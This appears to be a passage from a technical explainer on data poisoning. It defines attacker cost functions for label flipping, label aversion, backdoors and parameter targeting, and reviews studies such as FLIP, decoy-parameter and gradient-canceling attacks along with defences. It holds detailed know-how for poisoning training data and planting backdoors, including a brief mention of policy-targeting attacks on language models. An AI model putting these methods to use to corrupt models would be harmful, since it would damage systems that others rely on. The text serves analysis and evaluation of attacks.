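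If the xᵢ come from every class, the attacker's ideal model is the useless one that predicts y* for everything.

Some goals need more than one target label. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) defines a label-flipping attack as one that makes a model confuse two classes in both directions. Ma's label-targeting cost can express this goal because it gives each input its own target, which a single y* cannot do.

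### Towards a label or away from one

An attacker who wants wrong answers and doesn't care which ones can use Ma's label-aversion cost:

C(θ) = −(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

A label-aversion attacker wants a high loss on the true labels yᵢ. Because the general problem is a minimisation, the loss enters the cost with a minus sign, so the cost is never positive. Zero is therefore the worst possible cost for this attacker, whereas it is the best possible cost for a label-flipping attacker.

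With ten classes, a truck can be misclassified in nine ways, and the label-aversion attacker accepts any of them. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the label-aversion and label-flipping attackers want the same predictions. They may still prefer different models, because the loss −ln p has no upper limit. Suppose that a model gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on nine inputs and e⁻⁵⁰ on a tenth. It makes one mistake, and its label-aversion cost is about −5.0. A second model gives the true label a probability of 0.1 on all ten inputs. It makes ten mistakes, but its label-aversion cost is only −2.3, so the label-aversion attacker prefers the first model. The label-flipping attacker prefers the second, because its label-flipping cost is 0.1, compared with 4.1 for the first. A label-aversion attacker who wants many errors might therefore do better by capping the loss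 on each input.

Ma and colleagues ran both attacks on 317 artificial points in a plane and scored them on the same labelled evaluation points. The label-targeting attacker moved training points into agreement with the evaluation labels, and the label-aversion attacker moved them the opposite way. A model that gives every label a probability of one half has a cost of 0.69 under label targeting and −0.69 under label aversion. With ten altered points, the costs were 0.49 and −0.60, so the model under the label-aversion attack still had a lower loss than guessing. With all 317 altered, the costs reached 0.32 and −1.79.

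### Ten patients and a threshold of 0.69

Ma and colleagues also attacked a medical classifier that uses six measurements to predict whether a patient's vertebrae are abnormal. The dataset contains the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. They picked one abnormal patient at random, found the ten most similar abnormal patients, and gave all ten the target label "normal", so a completely successful attack would make the model classify all ten as normal.

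The learner was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability. It used enough random noise to be differentially private at ε = 0.1. The attacker used gradient descent to choose how to alter the records, and altered between 20 and 100 of them, depending on the run.

The researchers judged success by whether the expected cost fell below ln 2, or about 0.69. As with the backdoor cost, a loss below 0.69 for one patient and one trained model means that the prediction has flipped. With only two labels, a flipped prediction also means a loss below 0.69, because the model predicts "normal" only when it gives that label a probability above one half. The expected cost fell below 0.69 both for a learner that added noise to its training objective and for one that added noise to the finished parameters.

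But this cost is an average over ten patients and 2,000 training runs with different noise, so it can be below 0.69 even when some of the losses are above 0.69. If a model gives "normal" a probability of 0.6 for nine patients and 0.2 for the tenth, the average loss is 0.62, but the tenth patient still gets the correct diagnosis. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 for one patient and 0.49 for the other nine, the average loss is 0.64, but only one prediction is flipped.

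Such an uneven result is unlikely here, because the ten patients are similar and the model will tend to give them similar scores. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. If all ten patients have a loss of 0.3 in 60% of runs and 1.1 in the other 40%, the expected cost is again 0.62, but the attack flips no predictions in the second group of runs.

If all ten predictions flip in every run, the expected cost must be below 0.69, but a cost below 0.69 doesn't prove that they all flip. Because the logistic loss is a convex function of the weighted sum, Jensen's inequality shows only that a model with the average of the trained parameters would classify a patient with the average of the ten patients' measurements as normal. To guarantee ten flips in a single model, its cost would have to be below 0.069, since one failure adds at least that much to the average. Counting the flipped predictions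 in each run would show directly whether all ten flip.

### One name for a goal and a manipulation

The orthopaedic attack has a label-flipping goal, but the attacker changed only the patients' measurements, not the training labels. Many papers use "label flipping" to mean poisoning that changes only labels, so this attack would not count. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* defines label flipping as replacing a label with the other one in a two-class problem, or with a random wrong one if there are more classes. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the attacker relabels malicious rows as benign in the examples that a model reads, to lower the model's overall accuracy.

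Xie and colleagues use "label-flipping" for both the method and the goal. In their 2023 threat model, attackers change training labels from a source class to a target class so that the model will misclassify test inputs in the same way. Their cost formula, however, depends only on the model's predictions, so it also applies to an attacker who produces those predictions without changing labels.

Early research on changing labels concerned support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Researchers had often studied wrong labels as random mistakes. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) instead considered an attacker who controls some of the training data, in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. They showed that the attacker could subvert the learner, and proposed a correction to make the learner more robust.

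*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study from about 2014 that was later posted as a preprint, turned the choice of flips into an optimisation problem. The attacker changes at most L labels to maximise the trained model's error on the original labels. This is a label-aversion goal with a budget of k = L, pursued through label-only poisoning. The problem is also NP-hard, so Xiao and his co-authors developed approximate methods.

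The effect of a label-flipping attack depends greatly on which labels the attacker flips. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, about 90% of the labels in any large region of the data are still correct, and a learner can often find roughly the right boundary. If the attacker makes the same number of flips within a region that holds 15% of the data, two thirds of the labels there are wrong.

### A backdoor installed through labels alone

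An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only labels, as Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. In their attack, FLIP, the model trains on clean images, some with wrong labels, and the trigger first appears at test time. Most earlier backdoor attacks put the trigger on training images, and many researchers thought this was necessary. An attacker using FLIP might be a group of crowd workers paid to label images, or someone who shares a model that others use to label their data.

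FLIP's objective is to choose the training labels that maximise

(attack success rate) + λ · (clean accuracy)

for a model trained on the clean images with those labels. This is the two-term backdoor cost with rates instead of losses and the sign reversed.

Solving this directly would mean tracing the effect of every label through the whole of training. Jha and colleagues instead train an "expert" model on conventionally backdoored data, with the trigger on some images, and record its parameters during training. They then search for labels on the clean images that make a training step end close to where the expert's step ended. They measure closeness by the squared distance between the two resulting sets of parameters, divided by the squared length of the expert's step. The goal is a backdoor, but the method minimises a distance between parameters, much as a parameter-targeting attack does.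 The search produces mixtures of labels, and the method then converts the most strongly wrong ones into ordinary flips.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, along with CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes. The table shows results from flipping 1,000 labels, averaged over ten runs. The wave trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image.

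| Dataset | Network | Trigger | Clean accuracy, no flips | Clean accuracy, 1,000 flips | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Wave | 92.38% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Corner patches | 92.52% | 90.80% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Three pixels | 92.57% | 90.00% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Wave | 94.09% | 92.73% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Wave | 93.00% | 91.11% | 48.0% |
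| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Wave | 78.96% | 77.61% | 82.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Wave | 61.61% | 61.45% | 56.0% |

The best results are striking for an attacker who changes only 2% of the labels and no images, but success depends heavily on the trigger and the network. The CIFAR-10 success rates were also measured only on images of trucks with the trigger added, and the attack was weaker when the attacker added the trigger to images from every other class. Relabelling random trucks as the target class took about ten times as many flips to install a backdoor and reduced clean accuracy much more.

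Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated two of the CIFAR-10 experiments with 1,500 flips. With the wave trigger, they got a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 99.8% in the original. With the corner trigger, a single run reached 32.4%, compared with 99.9%. The two teams may not have tested the same corner trigger, since Jha and colleagues put a patch in each corner of the image, whereas Dey and Islam's trigger alters nine pixels in total.

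### Redirecting inputs with correct labels

Clean-label attacks, by contrast, redirect ordinary inputs without changing any labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker picks a test input, then slightly alters training items that really belong to the target class so that the network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the test input. As the model learns to put the altered items in the target class, it tends to put the test input there too.

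A defence against "label flipping" may therefore fail to stop an attack with a label-flipping goal. For example, checking every training label for mistakes would not catch feature collision. FLIP would also go undetected if the defender only checked the images for tampering.

### When ordinary testing exposes the attack

Testing easily reveals flips that damage the whole model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that, on handwritten digits with 20% poisoning, logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 7.2 points of macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost no more than 0.75 points of accuracy at any of the three poisoning rates, so a small drop could mean that the learner resisted the attack.

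An attack on one rare class is much harder to detect from overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a network to identify vehicles at road junctions from about 9,600 sound clips, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. After Dahme changed 48 truck labels to "car", the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before.

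The attack would have been obvious from per-class accuracy, since the network recognised at most 4.3% of trucks, but it could hardly be seen in overall accuracy. Dahme argues that even the complete loss of a class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. This is true if the attack doesn't affect the other classes and the test set has the same mix of classes as the data.

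If the clean network had recognised nearly all trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't fall. The clean network may have been mistaking many trucks for something other than cars. An accuracy of 87.6% is also not impressive, since a network that always answered "car" would score about 84%. The figures are averages over only three training runs. A further test reportedly flipped 192 truck labels, although the training set had only about 182 trucks.

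The budget also looks larger as a share of the class. The 48 flips were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks used for training. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the attacker relabelled examples of network attacks as benign so that an intrusion detector would miss real ones. Flipping 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack labels had no measurable effect, but flipping 15% (170 labels) let 38.7% of attacks through. Anyone who tested only up to 10% would have concluded that the detector was safe. False alarms also fell as the detector classified more traffic as benign, so a team that monitored only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

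Dahme's second experiment was meant to install a backdoor by adding a bright square to the spectrogram (an image of the sound) of each relabelled truck. The network then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars both with and without the square, so the trigger contributed nothing. The backdoor cost was presumably low, but so was the label-flipping cost.

Per-class accuracy is much less useful for detecting an attack on a few inputs. Ten targeted inputs in a class with 1,000 test items can lower that class's accuracy by at most one percentage point, and overall accuracy on 10,000 items by at most 0.1 points. If the test set contains neither those inputs nor similar ones, the measured drop may be zero. A tester who suspected an attack on a cluster of patients would have to guess which cluster was targeted and test it separately.

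All these tests also need correct test labels. If the attacker labelled the test set too, and marked its trucks as cars, the tests would score a network as correct when it mistakes a truck for a car.

Checking the training labels can catch flips that testing misses, including FLIP's. Dey and Islam compared each image's label with the labels of similar images, on a version of FLIP that makes the network classify dog images containing the trigger as cats. They scored how well this check ranked flipped labels above correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check scored only 0.546 when they judged similarity with the poisoned network's own features, because the network had already learned the false labels. It scored 0.967 with features from a public image model that had not been trained on those labels.

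They then deleted suspicious images before retraining, using a related check that compares each image with the average of every class. This discarded 6% of the training data and removed the backdoor that made the model classify trucks as deer. For three pairs of classes that are easier to confuse, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack's success remained.

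## Writing down a parameter-targeting attack

A parameter-targeting attacker chooses a complete set of parameters, the target model θ*, and wants training to end as close to it as possible:

C(θ) = ½ ‖θ − θ*‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists of parameters. If the target is (1, 2) and training ends at (1.5, 1), the differences are 0.5 and −1, their squares add up to 1.25, and the cost is half of that, 0.625. The ½ only simplifies the gradient, which becomes θ − θ*. The formula contains no inputs, labels or loss, so one can score the attack without running the model.

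When the learner is random, the expected cost splits into two parts:

J(D') = ½ ‖average of M(D') − θ*‖² + ½ × (sum of the parameters' variances)

Even if the trained parameters equal θ* on average, the second part remains. If a learner adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 100 trained parameters, no choice of training data can bring the expected cost below ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Ma and colleagues tried the squared-distance cost in a two-dimensional experiment and attacked one learner that adds noise in this way.

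The cost also depends on the units of the parameters. In the lake example, the parameters are the line's slope, in days per year, and its height, in days. Suppose the attacker's target is a flat line. A model that has the target height but keeps the whole warming trend, with a slope of −0.1, has a cost of only 0.005, while a flat line that is one day too high has a cost of 0.5. An attacker who cares about the trend would have to give the slope more weight.

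### Choosing the model first

An attacker who targets parameters usually wants a model that behaves in a certain way, and targeting parameters splits the work into two steps. The attacker first finds a model that misbehaves as intended, then looks for data that makes training end at that model's parameters.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain why this helps. Fixing θ* in advance removes the inner search of the bilevel problem, so the attacker needn't retrain the model for every candidate dataset. If the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), training ends at θ* exactly when the gradient of the total loss is zero there:

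(sum of the clean items' gradients at θ*) + (sum of the poisoned items' gradients at θ*) = 0

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. The first sum doesn't depend on the poisoned items, so the attacker computes it once and then searches for items whose gradients cancel it.

Koh and his co-authors tested this on a spam filter trained on the Enron emails. The learner removed suspicious-looking items before training, and the attacker could add poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data. The fixed-target attack raised the test error from 3% to 22.5%. An attack that optimized the test loss directly reached 18.3%, and took 286 minutes to reach 17%, compared with 27 seconds for the fixed-target attack.

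A second advantage is that the search for data doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast "model-targeted" attacks with "objective-driven" ones, which optimise the goal directly and usually need a new design for each goal. A model-targeted attack can also improve on an objective-driven one. Suya's team added mislabelled items to the training data of a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s until its test error reached about 15%, which took 10,825 items. They then used the resulting model as θ* for a model-targeted attack, which reached a similar error with 6,192 items.

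### Where the target comes from

Koh and colleagues call their targets "decoy parameters". To find them, they train a model on the clean data and pick out test items on which it has a high loss. They flip the labels of those items, add several copies of the relabelled items to the clean data, and train a new model, whose parameters become the decoy.

This recipe is meant to produce a θ* with high test error and low loss on the clean training data. Low loss matters because the learner will settle on another model if θ* fits the clean data badly. Items with a high loss under their true label tend to have a low loss under the flipped one, so the model can learn the flipped items without changing much. The attacker uses the flipped items only to find θ* and never sends them to the victim, so they don't count towards the poisoning budget. For the Enron data, Koh's team generated 99 decoys, dropped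 each one that had lower test error and higher training loss than another, and attacked with the remaining 48.

Koh and colleagues found that aiming for a decoy with a very high test error and missing it sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching one with a lower test error. An attack can therefore end with a fairly high C(θ) and still achieve what the attacker wanted.

Suya and colleagues improved the recipe by updating the model as they searched for high-loss items, instead of always using the clean model. On the 1s and 7s, the old and new recipes produced targets with almost the same test accuracy, 88.8% and 88.9%. But the total loss on the clean data was 4,941 for the old target and 3,233 for the new one. Their attack needed 5,810 poisoned items to get close to the old target and only 2,432 to get equally close to the new one.

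Another approach creates the target without using data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, use an existing method called gradient-based parameter corruption, which starts from the clean parameters and changes them directly, within a set distance, to lower accuracy. The result shows what an attacker with write access to the weights could do, and they then ask how much of that damage a data poisoner could reproduce. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses targets that misclassify a single test item, but only to estimate how hard that item is to attack.

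### Adding the point of greatest disagreement

Koh's attack needs the number of poisoned items in advance, and no theorem guarantees that it will approach the target. Suya and colleagues build the poisoned set one item at a time:

1. Train a model θₜ on the clean data and the poisoned items found so far.
2. Among all possible inputs and labels, find the pair (x, y) for which ℓ(θₜ, (x, y)) − ℓ(θ*, (x, y)) is largest.
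3. Add that pair to the poisoned set.
4. Stop if the largest difference is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to the first step.

The current model fits the new item badly and the target model fits it well, so training on the item tends to move the current model towards the target. In this scheme, the attacker can only add items, but may give them any features and labels within the input space.

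The largest difference in the second step also serves as the measure of distance:

D(θ, θ*) = max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ, (x, y)) − ℓ(θ*, (x, y))]

If D(θ, θ*) is at most 0.01, the loss of θ is at most 0.01 higher than the target's on every input and label. D is not a distance in the strict sense, because D(θ, θ*) and D(θ*, θ) can differ.

Suya and colleagues prove convergence in D. Their proof treats the attack as a game in which a learner repeatedly picks a model, an opponent picks an item, and the learner incurs that model's loss on the item. The regret, α(T), bounds how much more loss the learner accumulates over T rounds than the best single model would have. It therefore also bounds the learner's excess over θ*. In this attack, each round's excess is the largest one possible, which is D apart from a correction for the penalty on large parameters. If the total excess grows slowly, its average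 over the rounds must shrink, and at least one round must have an excess no larger than the average. After T poisoned items, the attacker has therefore seen a model with

D(θ, θ*) ≤ [α(T) + F(θ*) − F(θ_clean)] / (γT)

F is the total loss on the clean data, including the penalty, and θ_clean is the model that minimises it. The positive constant γ depends on the target and the task. A target θ* that fits the clean data well has a small F(θ*) − F(θ_clean), which explains why Suya's improved targets needed fewer items.

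The result requires either a strongly convex loss or a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, such as the squared length of θ. In the second case, the loss must also change at a limited rate as the parameters move. Under these conditions α(T) grows like log T, so D shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, one over the square root of the number of points. The target must also be attainable, meaning that some training set would lead the learner to it. The guarantee applies to the best model seen in the T rounds, which need not be the last.

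Convergence in D doesn't automatically imply convergence in C, but Suya and colleagues show that it does for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, under two conditions. The absolute values of each model's parameters must add up to at most B, and the input space must be large enough. If D(θ, θ*) is then at most ε, the absolute differences between the two models' parameters add up to at most Bε, so C(θ) is at most ½(Bε)². With B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the cost is at most 0.005.

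### A lower bound on the number of points

Suya and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can only add items needs some minimum number of them. Let f be the loss on one item plus the penalty. For any other model θ, the number of poisoned items k that makes training end at θ* satisfies

k ≥ [F(θ*) − F(θ)] / max over (x, y) of [f(θ, (x, y)) − f(θ*, (x, y))]

The numerator is θ's advantage over θ* on the clean data. The denominator is the most that one poisoned item can reduce that advantage. If θ has an advantage of 100 and no item can reduce it by more than 0.5, the attacker needs at least 200 items, since with fewer θ would still have an advantage over θ*. Every θ gives a valid lower bound, and the largest bound is the most informative.

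The table compares this bound with the number of items the attack used against support vector machines. On the Adult dataset of census records, the attacker wanted the model to classify one group of low-income people as high-income. The other attacks aimed to raise the overall test error, either on the 1s and 7s or on photographs of dogs and fish. The two accuracy columns give results for the same number of poisoned items.

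| Target | Poisoned items | Poisoning ratio | Lower bound | Accuracy after Suya's attack | Accuracy after Koh's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0% accuracy on the group | 1,866 | 12% | 1,667 | 0.5% (group) | 15.4% (group) |
| 1s and 7s, about 10% error | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 1s and 7s, about 15% error | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Dogs and fish, about 30% error | 169 | 9% | 83 | 71.7% | 71.8% |

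On Adult, the attack used only about 12% more items than the lower bound, so no attack could have reached the same model with many fewer. On the dogs and fish, it used twice as many items as the lower bound, so a better attack or a better bound may exist. The bounds are for the models the attack produced, which were close but not identical to the original targets.

On Adult, the distance remaining to the target after Suya's attack was less than 2% of that after Koh's, but the two attacks did about equally well at raising overall error on support vector machines. The difference was much larger for logistic regression. On a second Adult group, Koh's attack left 95.8% of the predictions correct and Suya's left 0.5%. Suya's team attributes this to Koh's optimisation problem, which becomes very hard to solve with the logistic loss.

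They report no lower bounds for logistic regression because they could not reliably find the largest loss difference, which appears in the bound's denominator. Lu and colleagues derived a bound for logistic regression that does not require this search.

### When the gradients can cancel

Lu and colleagues call a target "reachable" at a given poisoning ratio if some set of poisoned points makes the gradient of the total loss zero at θ*. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the clean items at θ*, p̄ the average gradient of the poisoned items there, and ρ the poisoning ratio. The condition is

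ḡ + ρ p̄ = 0

The poisoned gradients must point opposite to the clean ones, and they must be large if ρ is small. Whether they can be large enough depends on the loss.

In least-squares regression, the gradient for one item is (θ*·x − y)x, which can be arbitrarily large if the attacker can choose any x and y. The attacker can then reach any target at any ratio above zero. This fits the lake example, where changing one count was enough to flatten the line.

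In logistic regression, an item's influence has a limit. Write the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1, so that the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y θ·x)), and let t = y θ*·x. This number is positive when θ* classifies the item correctly, and larger when it does so with more confidence. The gradient at θ* is −yx/(1 + eᵗ), and its inner product with θ* is −t/(1 + eᵗ). If the inner product of ḡ with θ* is a, then taking the inner product of the whole condition with θ* gives

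a = ρ × (average of t/(1 + eᵗ) over the poisoned items)

To find the largest possible value of t/(1 + eᵗ), set its derivative to zero, which gives eᵗ(t − 1) = 1. The solution is t ≈ 1.2785, where the expression equals t − 1, or about 0.2785. More extreme items have less effect. At t = 5 the value is about 0.033, and at t = 10 it is about 0.0005, because θ* already fits such items almost perfectly and they barely contribute to the gradient. The attacker therefore needs

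ρ ≥ a / 0.2785

If a = 0.05, the poisoning ratio must be at least 0.18. With 10,000 clean items, the attacker needs at least 1,796 poisoned ones, or about 15% of the combined dataset.

Lu and colleagues derive the same threshold and call it τ. They write 0.2785 as W(1/e), using Lambert's W function, and round it to 0.28. When a is positive and the attacker can choose any input, reaching the threshold is also sufficient, because enough copies of one well-placed point will cancel the clean gradient. When a is negative, any ratio above zero is enough. Restrictions on the inputs, such as a fixed range for pixel values, can only make the target harder to reach, so the threshold remains a valid minimum.

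The number a is the rate at which the average clean loss rises as one scales up all the parameters in θ* together. When a is positive, shrinking θ* slightly makes the model less confident and lowers its clean loss, and the poisoned points have to counteract that. Lu's threshold is a special case of Suya's lower bound, in which the rival model θ is θ* shrunk by a tiny amount. With that choice, the difficult maximum in the denominator can be solved exactly.

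The calculation assumes no penalty on large parameters. Adding a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss raises the minimum ratio to (a + b)/(0.2785 − b), where b = c‖θ*‖². With a and b both equal to 0.05, the ratio rises from 18% to 44%. If b is 0.2785 or more, no amount of poisoned data is enough, and the target is unattainable in Suya's sense. A stronger penalty is not a general defence, because the attacker can choose another target. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable, since the learner becomes less able to fit the poisoned items.

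### What happens below the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold with an attack called Gradient Canceling. It starts from copies of clean items and adjusts their features, but not their labels, to make the combined gradient at θ* as small as possible. On a set of 200 points in a plane, they chose target parameters that misclassify every point. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the poisoning ratio was at or above τ, but failed below it.

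Their larger tests used targets from parameter corruption and image classifiers with ten or more classes. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each model lost, first when the researchers overwrote its parameters with θ* and then when they retrained it on poisoned data. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Model and dataset | θ* itself | τ | Ratio 0.03 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio τ |
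|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

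At a ratio of τ, poisoning did nearly as much damage as overwriting the parameters. But τ is large here, with about as many poisoned items as clean ones or more, and much of the damage occurred at ratios well below it. Logistic regression lost 63.83 points at a ratio of 0.1, 90% of what it lost at θ*. The threshold limits how close an attacker can get to one model, but other models can be nearly as harmful and much easier to reach.

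The values of τ in the table use the formula for two classes. For more classes, Lu and colleagues prove only a weaker minimum, about four times smaller with ten classes and eleven times smaller on TinyImageNet. They report the two-class value because they found it more indicative, but another of their experiments suggests that this value isn't a true minimum for ten classes. In that experiment, θ* was a logistic regression model from an earlier attack with a ratio of 1, yet its two-class τ was 2.33. If the earlier attack reached that model through training, as the matching accuracy suggests, a ratio of 1 was enough.

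Even the proven minimum ratio for the first row is about 0.29, so no attack at a ratio of 0.1 could have made training end at θ*. Accuracy still collapsed at that ratio.

These attacks could also use feature values outside the range of the clean images. Clipping the poisoned images to that range reduced the loss for logistic regression at a ratio of 0.1 from 63.83 points to 26.77. The attacker also needs to know the clean data and the model's architecture, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

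### Different parameters, the same predictions

The main objection to C(θ) is that very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points on a line, positive at −1 and 1 and negative at 0. Logistic regression can't separate them, so it learns a slope of zero and an intercept of ln 2, which gives every input a two-thirds probability of being positive. If the attacker's target has the same slope and twice that intercept, the probability rises to four fifths, but both models still classify every input as positive.

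By the formula above, reaching this target requires a poisoning ratio of at least 0.66. Adding two positive points at 0 to the three clean points is enough, since the data then contains four positives and one negative. This is a ratio of 0.67. But the attack doesn't change any predictions, because both models classify every input as positive.

The same effect can help an attacker. Halving all the parameters of the MNIST logistic regression target leaves its predictions unchanged but lowers τ from 1.15 to 0.54. At a ratio of 0.03, the attack on the halved target removed 44.11 points of accuracy instead of 22.97. At a ratio of 1, it removed 79.55 points, more than the target itself would have, so the trained model had not reached the target.

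In a neural network, the parameters can change without affecting even the probabilities. Take a network with one input and two hidden units, which outputs

v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

With (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) = (1, −1, 3, 5), the output is 3x for positive x and −5x for negative x. Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1, 5, 3), which computes the same function because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The squared distance between the two lists is 16, so C is 8, even though the attacker has what they wanted. A layer with h hidden units has h! such orderings. Multiplying the original w₁ by 10 and dividing v₁ by 10 also leaves the output unchanged, but makes C about 44.

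Conversely, a model can be closer to the clean one and behave much worse. Lu and colleagues compared parameter corruption with an earlier data-poisoning attack on the convolutional network. The poisoning attack changed the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Direct corruption, limited to a 50% change, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

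A cost of zero guarantees the target's behaviour, and for a given model a small enough cost guarantees something close to it. But a high cost doesn't show that the attack failed. Even if a defender proves that no attack within the budget can bring C below 5, the trained model may still be the target with two hidden units swapped, which behaves identically.

### Measuring behaviour instead

One solution, which Lu and colleagues point out, is to target every model with the desired behaviour, so that the attack succeeds if it reaches any of them. The cost is then the smallest value of ½‖θ − θ'‖² over all θ' in the set of targets. This works in principle, but they note that the set may be far too large to search.

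Squared distance can also be more meaningful when the attacker and the victim start training from the same parameters, because their hidden units are then more likely to end up in the same order. A shared start is plausible when both fine-tune the same public model, but much less so when the victim starts from random parameters that the attacker doesn't know.

Suya's distance D avoids the problem with hidden units because it depends only on losses. Swapping or rescaling units doesn't change any losses, so D stays at zero. Differences in confidence still affect D, even when they don't change predictions. In the example with three points, D is 0.18 from the clean model to the target and 0.51 in the other direction, although both models label every input positive. D is also a maximum over all possible inputs, so an input that nobody will ever use can make it large.

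An experiment by Suya and colleagues seems to show that D is also hard to compute for neural networks. They attacked a three-layer network to make it misread 1s as 7s. They gave the target and the retrained models the same starting parameters and trained on the whole dataset at once, because results otherwise varied wildly between runs. The measured loss difference dropped sharply and levelled off, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2 points, even after they had added more than half as many poisoned items as there were clean ones.

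Suya's team doesn't know why, but suspects a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal. But if the true maximum loss difference had been close to zero, the model's loss on 1s labelled as 7s would have been nearly as low as the target model's, and it would have misread the 1s that the target model clearly misread. Either the difference levelled off too high or the search missed the inputs with the largest differences, which can easily happen when the problem isn't convex. When the researchers restricted the search to mislabelled real images from the targeted class, both the loss difference and the distance between the two models' parameters fell towards zero, and the attack clearly outperformed random label flips.

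An attacker can also define the target as a function and compare outputs directly:

C(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖p(θ, xᵢ) − p*(xᵢ)‖²

Here p(θ, xᵢ) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers for input xᵢ, and p*(xᵢ) is the list the attacker wants. Any two networks that compute the same function have the same cost, and the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture to state the goal. Kusaka and colleagues do something similar for language models, where the target is a policy, meaning a rule for how likely each answer should be. But the attacker again has to choose the inputs x₁ to xₘ, and the cost doesn't depend on what the model does on any other input.

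## Choosing the goal that matches the threat

The same trained model can have a low cost for one attacker and a high cost for another, so an evaluator who picks the wrong cost can miss a successful attack or report a failed one as successful. A classifier with three parameters shows how this happens, and it is small enough that all three costs can be worked out by hand.

### Four models, three costs

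The three parameters are a weight on one feature, a weight on the trigger and a bias. For an input with feature x and trigger coordinate t, the model computes a score

s = (feature weight) × x + (trigger weight) × t + bias

and predicts +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative. The coordinate t is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on triggered ones. The loss for a label y is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)).

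The attacker scores each model on two test inputs, with features −1 and −0.5. Both have true label −1, and the target label y* is +1. The target model θ* = (2, 4, 0) classifies both inputs correctly unless the trigger is present.

The clean model, (2, 0, 0), gives the trigger zero weight, so its scores are −2 and −1 with or without it. Its losses for the label +1 are ln(1 + e²) = 2.13 and ln(1 + e) = 1.31, which average to a backdoor cost of 1.72. A trigger weight of 4 raises the triggered scores to 2 and 3 and lowers the backdoor cost to 0.088. The last column of the table gives the clean loss on the same two inputs.

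| Model | Parameters | Backdoor cost | Label-flipping cost | Parameter-targeting cost | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 0, 0) | 1.72 | 1.72 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Backdoored | (2, 4, 0) | 0.088 | 1.72 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Flipped class | (2, 0, 3) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 12.5 | 1.72 |
| Rescaled backdoor | (4, 8, 0) | 0.010 | 3.07 | 10 | 0.073 |

The flipped-class model has no backdoor, since its trigger weight is zero. Its backdoor cost is still only 0.22 because it predicts +1 for both inputs, with or without the trigger. With a bias of 6 instead of 3, the cost would be 0.012, well below the backdoored model's. Ranking by backdoor cost would then put a model without a backdoor ahead of one that has it.

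Adding the clean loss corrects the ranking. With equal weight on both terms (λ = 1), the total is 0.31 for the backdoored model and 1.94 for both the flipped-class model and the clean model. With a bias of 6, the total rises to 4.52.

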